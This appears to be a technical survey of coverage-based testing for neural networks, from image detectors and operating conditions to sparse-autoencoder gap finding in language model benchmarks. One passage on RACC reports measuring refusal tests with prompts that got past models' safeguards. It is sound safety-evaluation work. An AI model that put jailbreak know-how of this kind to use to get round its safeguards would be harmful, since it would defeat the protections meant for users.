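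There is good evidence that surprise is related to errors. On both the digits and the colour pictures, accuracy fell as the researchers included more surprising test images. They also retrained networks on 100 altered images drawn from narrower or wider ranges of surprise, and the widest range gave the best result in 13 of 23 set-ups. But the choice of layer can reverse the result. For one type of adversarial digit, the likelihood score in the first layer they examined scored 99.5 at separating altered images from ordinary ones, on a scale where 50 equals guessing and 100 is perfect. In the deepest layer it scored 38, because the altered images were less surprising there than the ordinary ones. An engineer should therefore compute surprise on several layers before treating a bucket as full.

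### Latent-space coverage

Developers who use activations to find test gaps need a new list of gaps after every retraining. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl avoid this by measuring coverage on the inputs alone. They first train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses an image to a few numbers, called latent factors, and the decoder rebuilds an image from them. Training adjusts both networks so that the rebuilt image resembles the original and the factors roughly follow a chosen distribution, usually a bell curve. In handwritten digits, for example, a factor may correspond to a digit's slant or stroke thickness.

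They then cut each of the d factors into k ranges that hold equal shares of the training images. Each combination of ranges is a cell, and coverage is

MCC(T) = (cells that at least one test input reaches) / kᵈ

A tester can pick a point in an empty cell and decode it into an image of what is missing, which is not possible with an empty surprise bucket. In a demonstration with two factors, Byun and colleagues selected 45 handwritten digits and deliberately left out all 2s and 6s. The digits reached about a third of the cells. Decoding some of the empty cells produced 2s and 6s, and decoding another produced a 0 in a style that the set lacked.

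The number of cells grows quickly with the number of factors. The main experiments used seven factors with five or six ranges each, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Each test set was capped at 10,000 images, so it could cover at most 12.8 percent of the cells in the first case and 3.6 percent in the second. Since most cells had to be empty, a single empty cell meant little, as with the on/off patterns of a whole layer.

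The score can still help to select varied tests. The researchers went through a large pool of images in random order and kept each one that reached a new cell. On three steering networks, 31 to 65 percent of the kept images revealed errors, compared with 16 to 17 percent of randomly chosen images. On three digit networks, only 7 to 8 percent of the kept images did, compared with about 11 percent of randomly chosen ones. The method probably did better on the steering networks because driving recordings show mostly ordinary road, so a random selection does too.

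*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) filters out invalid images, such as digits distorted beyond recognition, before measuring coverage, because they would inflate it. It counts combinations of ranges for three factors at a time and leaves out those that are too improbable under the learned distribution. For seven factors with five ranges each, this gives at most 4,375 combinations, compared with 78,125 cells when all seven factors are combined. Each image covers 35 of these combinations, so a realistic test set can cover a good part of them.

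Both methods depend on what the autoencoder has learned. If its training images contain no wheelchair users, it may, like the tested network, have nothing that represents them. A filter trained on the same images might reject a valid picture of a wheelchair user as unfamiliar. The autoencoder may also miss small objects. For example, it can rebuild a street almost perfectly without a distant pedestrian because the pedestrian occupies so few pixels.

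### TopoMap: grouping inputs by their features

Dividing every factor into ranges creates many cells in which no real input could fall. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) instead compresses the available inputs with one of several standard methods and groups them with a clustering algorithm. It starts with one cluster per class and adds more until the extra clusters hardly improve the prediction of an input's class. To choose among compression and clustering methods, it trains a separate network to tell the clusters apart and keeps the map of clusters whose most easily confused pair this network separates best.

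The researchers applied TopoMap to six datasets of digits, small colour pictures, speech, news articles, road images and images of eyes, and obtained between 9 and 138 clusters per dataset. The separate network distinguished pairs of clusters with an average accuracy of at least 98 percent on every dataset. Its accuracy on the hardest pair ranged from 44 percent for speech to 99 percent for road images. In the digit map, one cluster contained thin, slanted 5s and another contained thick, compact ones. Clusters of horse pictures differed mainly in their backgrounds, which suggests that the map groups pictures by appearance more than by meaning.

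They also asked people to sort images into pairs of clusters, with 20 participants for each of four questionnaires. On digits, people tended to do well on the same pairs as the network, with a correlation of 0.74. On the colour pictures, the correlation was 0.35 and not statistically significant. Engineers therefore cannot always describe a cluster that a network can recognise.

The largest experiment tested whether errors concentrate in particular clusters. De Vita and colleagues deliberately damaged networks, for example by training them on wrong labels, and looked for clusters on which the damaged network did measurably worse than the original. On average, clusters containing 9 percent of the test inputs were enough to expose the damage, while random selections of the same size exposed it 65 percent of the time. On digits, 96 percent of the inputs in the selected clusters helped to expose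 the damage, compared with 88 percent for DeepHyperion, an earlier tool whose features people have to define by hand.

The comparison with random selection overstates TopoMap's advantage, because the researchers ranked the clusters by their share of inputs on which the damaged network did worse, and kept adding clusters until the damage showed. This guaranteed TopoMap a 100 percent success rate. A tester who has not yet found the errors cannot rank clusters this way. The experiment does support the view that errors cluster by input features, although random selection did almost as well for the eye images.

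A tester could find gaps with such a map by comparing how the training and test inputs are distributed over it. If a cluster holds 2 percent of the training images but 0.1 percent of the test images, the test set covers that cluster thinly. De Vita and colleagues propose using the map to find under-represented regions, but their experiments measured how well it locates errors. The map also can't reveal a kind of input that is missing from both sets, because that input forms no cluster.

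### Coverage of stated operating conditions

A list of operating conditions can include things that no recording contains yet. Suppose the engineers of the pedestrian detector describe its operational design domain by five conditions with four values each:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog |
| Place | Street, crossing, car park, tunnel |
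| Person | Walking adult, child, wheelchair user, adult with pushchair |
| Visibility | Full, legs hidden, half hidden, mostly hidden |

Five conditions with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Collecting images for all of them would be expensive, and each further condition with four values would multiply the number by four. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes considering only k conditions at a time, an approach called k-projection coverage. With k = 2, there are ten pairs of conditions with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations each, or 160 in total. The reduction is larger when there are more conditions. Twenty conditions with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairwise ones.

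One image covers ten of the 160 pairwise combinations, one for each pair of conditions, and sixteen well-chosen images can cover all 160. But those sixteen images leave untested 1,008 of the 1,024 full combinations and 480 of the 640 combinations of three conditions. For example, the detector could pass tests on a wheelchair user in an unlit night scene, a half-hidden wheelchair user, and a half-hidden adult in an unlit night scene, yet never be tested on a half-hidden wheelchair user in an unlit night scene. Covering every pair is a minimum to reach before testing combinations of three or more conditions.

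One image per combination is also too few to measure an error rate. Cheng and colleagues therefore let experts give each value a weight, and require as many images for a combination as the product of its weights. The coverage is

cov(k) = (sum of min(images present, images required)) / (sum of images required)

where both sums run over all combinations of values for every choice of k conditions. If "wheelchair user" and "unlit night" have a weight of 3 and all other values have a weight of 1, the combination of the two requires nine images. Five such images add 5 to the upper sum and 9 to the lower one, and any images beyond the ninth add nothing. The total requirement for the detector rises from 160 to 228.

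Experts can also write rules that exclude impossible combinations. For example, a rule that it never rains in a tunnel removes two pairwise combinations, leaving 158, and reduces the number of full combinations to 896. The researchers proved that finding the smallest set of scenarios for full coverage is NP-complete for k = 3, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their tool instead uses integer programming to propose the next scenarios that raise coverage most.

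In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) objects that combinatorial tests do not account for how often conditions occur in use. The weights do not solve this because they reflect experts' judgments of importance rather than the probabilities in the operational profile.

### Binning and filtering continuous conditions

Many conditions are continuous quantities such as distance or speed, and an engineer has to decide where one range ends and the next begins. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, describe a procedure for this from the German Aerospace Center. Engineers first merge closely related parameters and work out how the remaining ones depend on one another. They use these dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They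 then cut each parameter into bins, which should be finer where the parameter matters more to safety. The ODD coverage score is

r = (remaining combinations that at least one test reaches) / (all remaining combinations)

and the method demands r = 1. This counts full combinations, so the filtering has to keep their number manageable. Every combination has the same weight in the score, but a critical range with finer bins has more combinations and so contributes more to the total.

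The researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. It has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous advice. The researchers divided each variable into bins, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. The other aircraft always flies level in the simulated encounters, so they treated its vertical speed as a single bin. They did the same with the previous advice, on the grounds that it doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. That left 192,000 combinations.

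Two filters reduced the number further. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft cannot get dangerously close in the time left. Their own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a conflict means an altitude difference below 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest relevant difference in feet is therefore

h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 τ)

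where 1,500 is the limit of the domain. At 10 seconds, it is about 633 feet. The second filter removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together, the filters left 76,416 combinations, about 60 percent fewer.

The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but reached only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6 percent. Before filtering, the data had reached 6,455 of 192,000, or 3.4 percent. The score fell because the filters removed more than two thirds of the combinations the data had reached. The remaining 74,415 untested combinations are listed explicitly, and an engineer can turn each one into a new simulation.

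The researchers say the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but this depends on their assumptions. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at 10 seconds rises from 633 to about 1,167 feet. The second filter is harder to defend because it assumes that the system under test behaves correctly. The system's advice can change the aircraft's course, so wrong advice to two aircraft that are moving apart could bring them together.

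The method does not currently handle purely categorical parameters. An engineer can turn "time of day" into a level of brightness, but "child" and "wheelchair user" have no natural order. The detector's engineers would need to handle the kind of person separately, for example with k-projection coverage.

A companion paper, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, adds an earlier check. Before counting combinations, engineers compare how often each value of a parameter occurs in the data, Q, with how often it should occur, P. The order matters because correcting a shortage means adding data, which changes the combinations. One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

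D = the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all bins

The paper suggests treating values of D below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. Under these limits, a test set can be rated excellent even if it has too few images of a rare condition. Suppose unlit nights should make up 5 percent of the detector's test images but account for only 1 percent, while the other kinds of light keep their proportions to one another. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.04, which counts as excellent although four fifths of the expected unlit-night images are missing. Engineers should therefore also compare the shares bin by bin.

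### How the views differ

| | Activation patterns | Learned input features | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Surprise coverage | Latent-space coverage, TopoMap | k-projection coverage, ODD coverage score |
| What they need | Access to the network's activations, and the training data | A large collection of inputs, and a second model or a clustering algorithm | A list of conditions from experts, and a label for each condition on every test input |
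| What they miss | Different inputs that produce the same score, and differences that the network ignores | Kinds of input absent from the collection, and small details lost in compression | Any factor that nobody listed, and variation within a single value |
| What a gap means to a person | Usually unclear without example inputs | Often visible in a decoded picture or in sample images, but without a name | Clear from the names of the conditions |
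| After retraining the network | Measure again | The same regions still apply | The same regions still apply |

The stated operating conditions are a natural starting point for a safety engineer because a gap such as "unlit night, wheelchair user" shows what data to collect. But they can only reveal gaps in the factors someone has listed. If a detector fails on people in reflective jackets and clothing isn't on the list, full coverage of the list won't reveal the problem. A search through activations may find such a factor because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of it, but its results need interpretation. For language models, researchers try to use sparse autoencoder features to name what the search finds.

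Stefani and colleagues regard coverage of parameters and coverage of a network's internal space as complementary, because inputs with different meanings can end up close together inside a network, while similar inputs can end up far apart. A list of gaps in one space therefore cannot replace a list of gaps in the other.

### Checking an activation gap against the named conditions

An engineer can connect the two lists by finding real inputs that fall into an activation gap and labelling their conditions. Suppose no image in a test set of 10,000 drives a certain unit of the pedestrian detector into the top quarter of its training range. The check could run as follows:

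1. Run the detector on images outside the test set, such as 200,000 unlabelled frames from road recordings, and keep those that land in the gap. Suppose there are 40.
2. Label these 40 frames with the five conditions. Suppose 26 of them, or 65 percent, show a wheelchair user at an unlit night.
3. Label a random sample of the other frames to see how common that combination is in general. Suppose it occurs in about 0.1 percent of all frames, or 200 in total. It is then 650 times as common in the gap as in the recordings.
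4. Count how many test images show the combination. Suppose there are three.

This combination of conditions probably explains the gap, and the list of conditions confirms that the test set has few images there. Only 26 of the 200 frames with this combination (13 percent) land in the gap, so one new image would probably miss it. With 20 new images, the chance that at least one lands in the gap is about 94 percent. The engineer should run each new image through the detector to see whether it lands in the gap, and should look at the other 14 frames in the gap for a second cause.

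The gap may be due to chance, as with rare regions of the training data. At a rate of 40 in 200,000 frames, a random test set of 10,000 would miss the region about one time in seven, so the gap is only weak evidence of a badly collected test set.

If the test set instead contains 300 images of wheelchair users on unlit nights but none of them fall in the gap, the named conditions don't explain the gap. The engineer should then compare the frames inside the gap with test images that have the same labels, and look for a difference that isn't on the list of conditions, such as headlights shining directly into the camera. Any such difference should be added to the list. If the search finds no frames in the gap, the recordings may not be varied enough, or no valid input may be able to reach it.

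The comparison should also look for combinations of conditions that are missing from the tests even though their images would fall only in activation regions the tests already reach. These combinations should still be tested, because the network may be failing to distinguish them from tested cases. For example, the detector may produce similar activations for a wheelchair user and a parked bicycle.

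## Finding missing features in the tests of language models

A short list of conditions such as light, weather and visibility covers much of what a pedestrian detector has to handle, but nobody can write a comparable list for a language model, a network that continues text, because people use it for anything from arithmetic to medical questions. Developers usually test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and report one average score for each. They can't tell from an average which subjects the questions leave out. Researchers can look for these gaps in the model's activations, but first they need regions that correspond to recognisable subjects.

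### Why single units make poor regions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes new activations at every token. A question of 200 tokens therefore gives 200 points in a layer's activation space, where a picture gives one. If a tester counts a unit as covered when it fires on any token, long questions cover more units just because they are long. For example, a unit that fires on a random 1 percent of tokens has about a 10 percent chance of firing at least once in a question of ten tokens, and about an 87 percent chance in one of 200.

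The number of units is another obstacle. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RACC* that criteria such as k-multisection coverage require every unit's range over the full training data, which is impractical to collect for a model with billions of parameters. They list only five neuron criteria that work at this scale, including plain neuron coverage, top-k coverage and NeuraL Coverage. In their main experiments, a set of harmful requests alone brought plain neuron coverage to about 99 percent or more, leaving almost no gaps to investigate.

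Single units also tend to respond to several unrelated things, which *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives as a main reason for looking beyond single units. If one unit responds to both football and legal contracts, a benchmark full of football questions covers it, so neuron coverage does not show that contracts are missing. This does not settle whether neuron criteria still help to find failures in language models.

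### Turning activations into labelled features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that separates such mixtures. Its encoder turns a layer's activations h at one token into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here σ is a function that never gives a negative output, such as the ReLU. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and the matching entry of z is the feature's strength. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following sum small:

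(squared distance between h and ĥ) + α × (penalty for active features)

Some versions fix the number of active features instead of using a penalty.

An example with two units and three features shows why this helps. Suppose "dates" has the direction (1, 0), "recipes" has (0, 1) and "football" has (0.6, 0.8). A token with activations (3, 4) could be football at strength 5, or dates at strength 3 together with recipes at strength 4. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but a penalty on total strength is 5 for football alone and 7 for the combination, so training favours football alone. A token with activations (3, 0) is dates at strength 3. The first unit has the value 3 for both tokens, so it can't distinguish football from dates, but the features can.

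The full set of features is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the layer has units. For a single layer, public dictionaries have about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and 65,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models. To label a feature, a program collects the texts that activate it most and prompts a language model to briefly describe what they have in common.

A tester can then treat each feature as a region and look for features that the test questions hardly activate. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses a similar rule to list the features a dataset lacks and generates text to supply them.

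### The Competency Gaps method

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, developed a fuller procedure. For feature c and question i, they first average the feature's strength over the tokens:

s(c, i) = (sum of c's strengths over the tokens of i) / (number of tokens in i)

This prevents long questions from dominating. A feature with strength 5 on a single token then counts as 0.5 in a ten-token question but only 0.01 in a 500-token one.

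The coverage of a feature in benchmark b compares its total with that of the average feature:

cov(c, b) = (sum of s(c, i) over the questions in b) / (mean of this sum over all features)

A value of 1 means that the feature is as active as the average feature in that benchmark. The researchers then average the coverage over all benchmarks in the suite, counting 0 for any benchmark that doesn't activate the feature. They apply two rules to the result:

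- A feature is missing if its average coverage is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067.
- Of the remaining features, the tenth with the lowest coverage are underrepresented.

A separate score measures how well the model does on questions that involve the feature. If m(i) is the model's score on question i, between 0 and 1, then

perf(c, b) = (sum of m(i) × s(c, i)) / (sum of s(c, i))

Questions that activate the feature strongly therefore have more weight in the score. The researchers average the score over the benchmarks that activate the feature, and call the feature a model gap if the average is below 0.0067.

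The next table applies both scores to a benchmark of three questions and a dictionary of four features.

| | Model's score | Arithmetic | Dates | Recipes | Polite refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Coverage | | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Performance | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | Undefined |

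The benchmark has no questions that test polite refusal, so it can't measure whether the model refuses well. It has some questions about dates, but the model scores poorly on them. The first problem requires adding questions to the benchmark, while the second requires improving the model.

The rules are less strict than their names suggest. In a suite of ten benchmarks, a feature with a coverage of 0.06 in one benchmark and 0 in the other nine still counts as missing, because its average is 0.006. The underrepresented group always contains a tenth of the remaining features, so its size can't be used to judge whether the testing is adequate. Coverage also mixes strength with the number of questions, so one question with s = 0.5 counts as much as fifty with s = 0.01. The rule for model gaps requires no minimum number of questions, so a feature that is active in only one question scores 0 and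 becomes a model gap if the model gets that question wrong.

### What ten benchmarks left out for Llama 3.1 8B

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Coverage was low for most features and very high for a few. The most covered features included one for discussions of English football and one for the start of a new conversation.

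The suite missed 314 features, or less than 1 percent of the 45,199 that had labels. Many of them concern the assistant's own instructions, abilities and limits, such as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Others concern law and regulation. One of the features with the lowest coverage was for keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play.

These results are plausible, since an assistant has little reason to discuss its role when solving a mathematics problem. But part of the gap may come from averaging only over the tokens of the question, because a feature for explaining a refusal would probably be most active in the model's reply. The researchers did include replies when they analysed conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. A feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered,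 so the choice of text doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

The model's weakest features included polite rejection, dates and cooking times. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may score badly because it happens to occur in the hardest questions. In one follow-up, they wrote two versions of a logic problem to test a low-scoring feature for foreign names in another model, Qwen3-4B. The model solved the problem in eight of ten runs when the characters had no names, and in three of ten when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. This only weakly supports the finding, because the researchers tried only one problem and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

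They also checked several benchmark gaps against the questions. In SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, the features for compilation and computer security had very low coverage, and none of the benchmark's twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, the features for "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" rarely occurred together, and a search confirmed that the exam has no question on the Cuban Missile Crisis. These gaps are the best evidence for the method because anyone can verify them without trusting the dictionary.

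The researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions, and report a standard deviation of 0.025 for coverage. This is small compared with the average coverage of 1, but almost four times the limit for counting a feature as missing, so it is weak evidence that the same 314 features would be missing each time.

### How relevance changes the count

A benchmark of school arithmetic doesn't need questions about football. Bohacek and colleagues therefore asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each feature's label whether the feature could plausibly affect accuracy on a given benchmark. For the Llama dictionary, the share of features judged relevant ranged from 4.9 percent for WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles about pronouns, to 34.5 percent for Vectara, a test of factual accuracy.

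This makes the raw number of missing features a poor measure of a benchmark's quality. Every benchmark in the suite except Vectara missed at least 30 percent of the dictionary, or about 13,560 features. WinoGrande has only 2,232 relevant features. Even if it missed all of them, at least 11,328 of its missing features would be irrelevant. The same subtraction gives a minimum for other benchmarks:

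| Benchmark | Relevant features | Share of dictionary | Minimum irrelevant, out of 13,560 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 2,232 | 4.9% | 11,328 (84%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4,423 | 9.8% | 9,137 (67%) |
| BBQ (social bias) | 6,415 | 14.2% | 7,145 (53%) |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 9,445 | 20.9% | 4,115 (30%) |
| AGI Eval (human exams) | 14,900 | 33.0% | 0 |

The true numbers are probably much higher, because a benchmark is unlikely to miss every relevant feature. The share of relevant features that are missing is more useful than the raw figure. If WinoGrande missed 100 of its 2,232 relevant features, that share would be 4.5 percent, while the raw figure would still be at least 30 percent.

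The relevance judgements contain errors because the judging model was given only the labels. They also depend on the dictionary. For Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the model rated 53.1 percent of Gemma's features as relevant but only 30.7 percent of Llama's. Relevance to a benchmark also differs from relevance to a product. For example, polite refusal may not matter for pronoun puzzles but matters a great deal for a public chatbot. A safety engineer should therefore judge the features against the model's intended use, and judge the suite as a whole instead of expecting every benchmark to cover everything.

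### Measuring only what concerns safety

Wei and colleagues avoid most irrelevant features by restricting coverage to a few directions linked to harmful requests. Their criteria, called RACC, apply to tests of whether a model refuses such requests. They build the regions as follows:

1. Choose 100 harmful requests, spread evenly over the kinds of harm to be tested. This is the calibration set.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations in four middle layers.
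3. In each layer, apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the recorded points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on. Keep the first 64 directions.
4. Score each test prompt x on each direction.

The score on direction j is

f(j, x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where vⱼ is the direction, h(x) the prompt's activations and μ the mean over the calibration set. Six criteria then count regions in this smaller space. Most of them adapt criteria that testers already used for image networks.

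| Criterion | What counts as covered | Regions per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature | A direction on which some prompt scores above 5 | 64 |
| Top-k feature | A direction among the two strongest for some prompt | 64 |
| Feature intensity | One of ten value ranges on a direction | 640 |
| Semantic cluster | One of 32 groups formed from the calibration requests | 32 |
| Pairwise concept | Two directions that both score above 2.5 on the same prompt | 2,016 |
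| Cluster boundary | A group with a test prompt more than 8 units from its centre | 32 |

Unlike SAE features, these directions have no automatic labels. The researchers examined the prompts that scored highest on five of the directions and could describe each direction by a topic, such as deception, harassment or violence.

To test the criteria, they started with a set of harmful requests and added prompts of four kinds. Coverage under a good criterion should rise when the added prompts are varied or get past the model's safeguards, and should hardly change when they are harmless or only reword old requests. The table gives the average change in coverage for three models with about 7 billion parameters each, on requests from two public collections, SorryBench and ORBench. The columns for neuron criteria average the five criteria that work for large models.

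| Added prompts | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rephrased requests | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Prompts that got past the safeguards | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The criteria differ most clearly on harmless requests, which raised the neuron criteria more than any other addition. This is reasonable for a measure of general variety, because ordinary requests differ from harmful ones in many ways. But someone who chose safety tests by neuron coverage would collect mostly harmless prompts. Wei and colleagues confirmed this with a pool in which half the prompts were harmless or repetitive. When they selected half of the SorryBench pool by RACC, 70 percent of the selected prompts were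 useful. Only 25 percent were useful when they used the neuron criteria, which is worse than choosing at random.

RACC coverage also rose with the number of kinds of harm in a test set. With 100 prompts in each set, it was 21 percent higher for five kinds than for two, and 52 percent higher for ten. Coverage under the neuron criteria changed by about −4 and +1 percent in the same comparisons.

RACC depends heavily on its calibration set. In one experiment, the researchers calibrated it on two kinds of harm and then measured test sets that contained both, one or neither. Average coverage ranked the sets in the right order, but it fell by only 10 percent when one kind was missing and by only 25 percent when both were. A high score therefore can't establish that the tests include a particular kind of harm, so an engineer should also count the prompts of each kind.

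The directions may also reflect the length or style of harmful requests as well as the harm they involve, because principal component analysis finds how the requests differ from one another. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so whether a prompt meets a fixed rule such as "above 5" could depend on which sign the analysis happens to give. Taking the absolute value of the score would avoid this.

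The size of the calibration set matters too. Ten requests can define at most nine directions, and in the experiments they were too few to separate useful prompts from repetitive ones, but twenty were mostly enough. RACC also requires access to the model's activations, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

### Concepts that a dictionary leaves out

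RACC can find only gaps within its calibration set, and Competency Gaps is similarly limited to the features in its dictionary. If no feature represents drug interactions, for example, the subject can be absent from every benchmark without appearing on the list of gaps. The feature may be missing because the model doesn't represent the subject, in which case the model probably also handles it badly. Or the model may represent the subject, but the autoencoder, which never reconstructs the activations perfectly, leaves it in the reconstruction error.

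Conversely, a feature can be inactive even though the tests include its subject. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes two ways this happens. In splitting, the dictionary divides one concept among several features. In absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature for medicines might not activate on "aspirin" because a separate aspirin feature already represents it. A benchmark whose only medicine is aspirin would then seem to include no medicines.

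Before accepting that a gap is real, an engineer should search the test questions for its subject, as Bohacek and colleagues did for the Cuban Missile Crisis. Searching for unlisted subjects requires a different source, such as a description of the intended use or records of real conversations.

### What a label identifies

An engineer who searches the features for a subject relies on their labels, which may be misleading. One of Llama's weakest features has a label about adjusting image contrast, although the model processes only text. Bohacek and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it and found image metadata, tutorials and scripts for photo-editing software.

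Many features also share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. About 82 percent of the features shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Notes on these features record differences such as a preference for algebra or for scientific text. If a tester found that a "plural nouns" feature was missing from the tests, adding ordinary plural nouns might not activate it.

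McCann's figures probably overstate the problem for Competency Gaps. The 722 features come from two models and many layers, while a tester normally uses one dictionary for one layer. The labels also average three words, fewer than most of the Llama labels that Bohacek and colleagues quote. Still, the common method of scoring labels would not reveal the problem, because it checks whether a label predicts when its feature fires, and "plural nouns" may do that well for all 101 features.

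McCann proposes a stricter test, in which a tester picks two features that often fire together, collects texts that activate only one of them, and asks a language model which texts fit the first feature's label. If the label fits both features equally well, the model chooses correctly only about half the time. The test takes about 32 times as many queries per feature as one ordinary check, but a tester needs to run it only on the features that appear to be gaps.

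### Gaps that change with the dictionary

Even an accurate label describes a feature of one particular dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model, varying only the random numbers that set the starting point and order of training. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7 between the two). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. Most features reappeared in either nearly every other dictionary or almost none, and the first group was larger.

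Unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Rarely active features tend to have low coverage, so a list of missing features probably contains a disproportionate number of unstable ones. Many of these respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them hardly affected the model's predictions, so an engineer would probably gain little by writing new tests for them.

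A second dictionary is enough to identify most of them. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears at least 95 percent of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5 percent of the time. Few features lie in between, so checking whether a feature reappears in a second dictionary usually shows which group it belongs to. The engineer should then check that the matching feature also has low coverage.

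The unstable features of different dictionaries occupy roughly the same part of activation space, which suggests that they are different descriptions of something real. But that part effectively takes up about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions, so it is far too broad to test as a single region.

The features a dictionary learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With one common type of autoencoder, only 2.2 percent of the features closely matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 28.9 percent did after 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well. In one example from another type of autoencoder, a feature labelled as medical vocabulary best matched a reference feature for mathematical notation.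 A tester who trusted that match could therefore describe the same gap as medical questions under one dictionary and as mathematics under the other.

An engineer also cannot simply pick the best dictionary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard suite of quality measures and found that two fail basic checks. At some settings, their scores fell as the autoencoder received more training. When Chanin trained four similar variants three times each, the top-scoring variant on several other measures changed each time. The most reliable measure tests whether a few features are enough to recognise known concepts in 113 sets of texts, but even its scores did not reliably separate similar variants.

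Broad themes seem to depend less on the choice of dictionary than single features do. Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis of Llama's results with the activations and dictionary of Gemma 2 2B. The individual features differed, but similar themes, such as dates and durations, appeared among the weakest. They present this as agreement between themes, based on selected examples, and do not claim that the features correspond one to one. It is therefore safer to report the theme "refusals and the assistant's limits" as a gap than feature 53553.

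An engineer may not need a dictionary to look for a subject they can already name. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled the 113 sets of texts and compared classifiers that used SAE features with classifiers that used the model's activations directly. Adding the SAE classifiers to the available methods did not consistently improve results, even when training examples were scarce or wrongly labelled. An engineer can find out whether a benchmark contains refusals by training an ordinary classifier or reading a sample of the questions. The dictionary is more useful for suggesting subjects that nobody has thought to check.

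## Deciding whether a gap can be reached and building tests that reach it

A list of gaps, whether in neuron values, operating conditions or language-model features, usually includes some that no sensible test could fill. Engineers who try to fill every gap waste effort and may test the system on inputs it will never receive. Before building a test for a gap, engineers need to find out why the region is empty.

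### Five reasons for an empty region

| Reason | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is an artefact of a threshold | Move the threshold slightly and see whether existing tests fall into the region | Merge the region with its neighbour |
| The unit is dead, meaning that it outputs zero for every input | Calculate the largest sum that its incoming numbers allow | Remove it from the count |
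| The combination is impossible | Look for a rule that excludes it, or run a solver if the network is small | Remove it and record the reason |
| Only invalid inputs reach it | Let a program search for any input that reaches it, then have people look at the result | Build no tests, but keep the region on a separate list |
| Valid inputs reach it, but rarely | Search a large collection of recordings | Build tests |

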